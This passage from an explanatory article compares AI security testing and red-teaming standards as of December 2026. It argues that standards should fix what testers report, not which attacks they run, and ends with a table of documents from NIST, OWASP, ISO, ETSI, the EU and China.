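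The order called for government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so it is hard to say more about what the testers do.

It is debatable how voluntary the testing is, because a developer who expects the government to block a release has a strong incentive to agree to it. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the result is a licensing system in practice.

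### Do fixed standards age too fast?

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and took four years. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* describes ISO/IEC 42119-2 as an achievement after five years. Developers released several generations of models during those years. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* criticizes "the tedium and risks of ISO's slow processes", but accepts that getting so many people to agree takes effort. A company that tested only for the attacks in an old standard could be certified and still miss the attacks that criminals were using.

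A standard that takes years to draft can still be current when it appears. ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompt injection, a term that came into use only in the year work on the standard began. Standards bodies can also borrow from faster projects. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide that volunteers update constantly, says it shaped both 27090 and the draft security standard for the AI Act.

Buyers need standards to compare tests. Singapore's proposal describes current methods as "fragmented" and says that developers increasingly want common ones. Regulators have the same problem. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the AI Act's high-risk duties were delayed partly to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first. Without them, each provider would have to guess what "robust" means, and regulators would have to decide whether each interpretation was acceptable.

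A standard doesn't guarantee comparable results. Two companies can each score 92% under the Chinese standard using question banks of very different difficulty. Companies following ETSI's standard can truthfully report that they tested, but a buyer learns very little from that. Clauses as general as ETSI's will go out of date slowly because they require so little of testers. Results under Singapore's proposal may also be hard to compare if it leaves out all figures, since the success rate per test case depends heavily on the number of attempts.

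A more promising approach is to standardize what testers report and let the attacks change. A standard could require testers to state the model version, what access they had, whether the filters were on, what counted as success, the number of attempts per test case, and how often the judge was wrong. None of this depends on which attacks are current. Buyers could then tell whether two results were comparable, even if the tests were different. The shop could put these requirements in its next contract without waiting for ISO.

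Pass marks are hard to justify. A regulator may need one to decide whether a product can go on sale, and a minimum score on known attacks would at least catch careless developers. But the test also has to include questions the developer hasn't seen, and even then a pass is weak evidence that the product can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting.

The table compares the documents as they stood in early December 2026.

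| Document | Issuer | Binding? | What it asks a tester to do | Access level | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | US standards agency | No | Nothing; it classifies attacks | Describes several, sets none | None |
| ATLAS | MITRE | No | Nothing; it catalogues techniques | None | None |
| Top 10 for LLM applications, 2026 | OWASP | No | Nothing specific; it ranks risks | None | None |
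| AI Testing Guide | OWASP | No | Run numbered tests on the application, model, infrastructure and data | Depends on the test | No overall mark |
| GenAI Red Teaming Manual 1.0 | OWASP | No | Work through eight phases | Depends on the attack | Metrics, but no general mark |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO and IEC | No | Choose tests according to risk | No general level | No general mark |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | ISO and IEC, in development | No | Plan, run and report red teaming | Not settled | Not settled |
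| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | ISO and IEC, proposed by Singapore | No | Attack through prompts, and run benchmarks | Prompts and replies | Proposal avoids specific figures |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | No | Nothing specific; it advises defenders | None | None |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Not by itself | Test before release and again before deployment | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | European Union | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing directly; the system must resist attacks | None | No figure |
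| AI Act, Article 55 | European Union | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Carry out and document adversarial testing | None | None |
| General-purpose AI code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Union | Only on those who sign | Evaluate models, often with outside evaluators | "Adequate", with model internals where appropriate | No common mark |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese government | Recommended, but supports registration | Sample answers from question banks, and check data and records | Unfiltered replies, training data and records | 90% safe answers, plus limits on refusals |
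| Voluntary testing framework | White House | Officially not | Measure a model's hacking ability | Early access; details not public | Not public |
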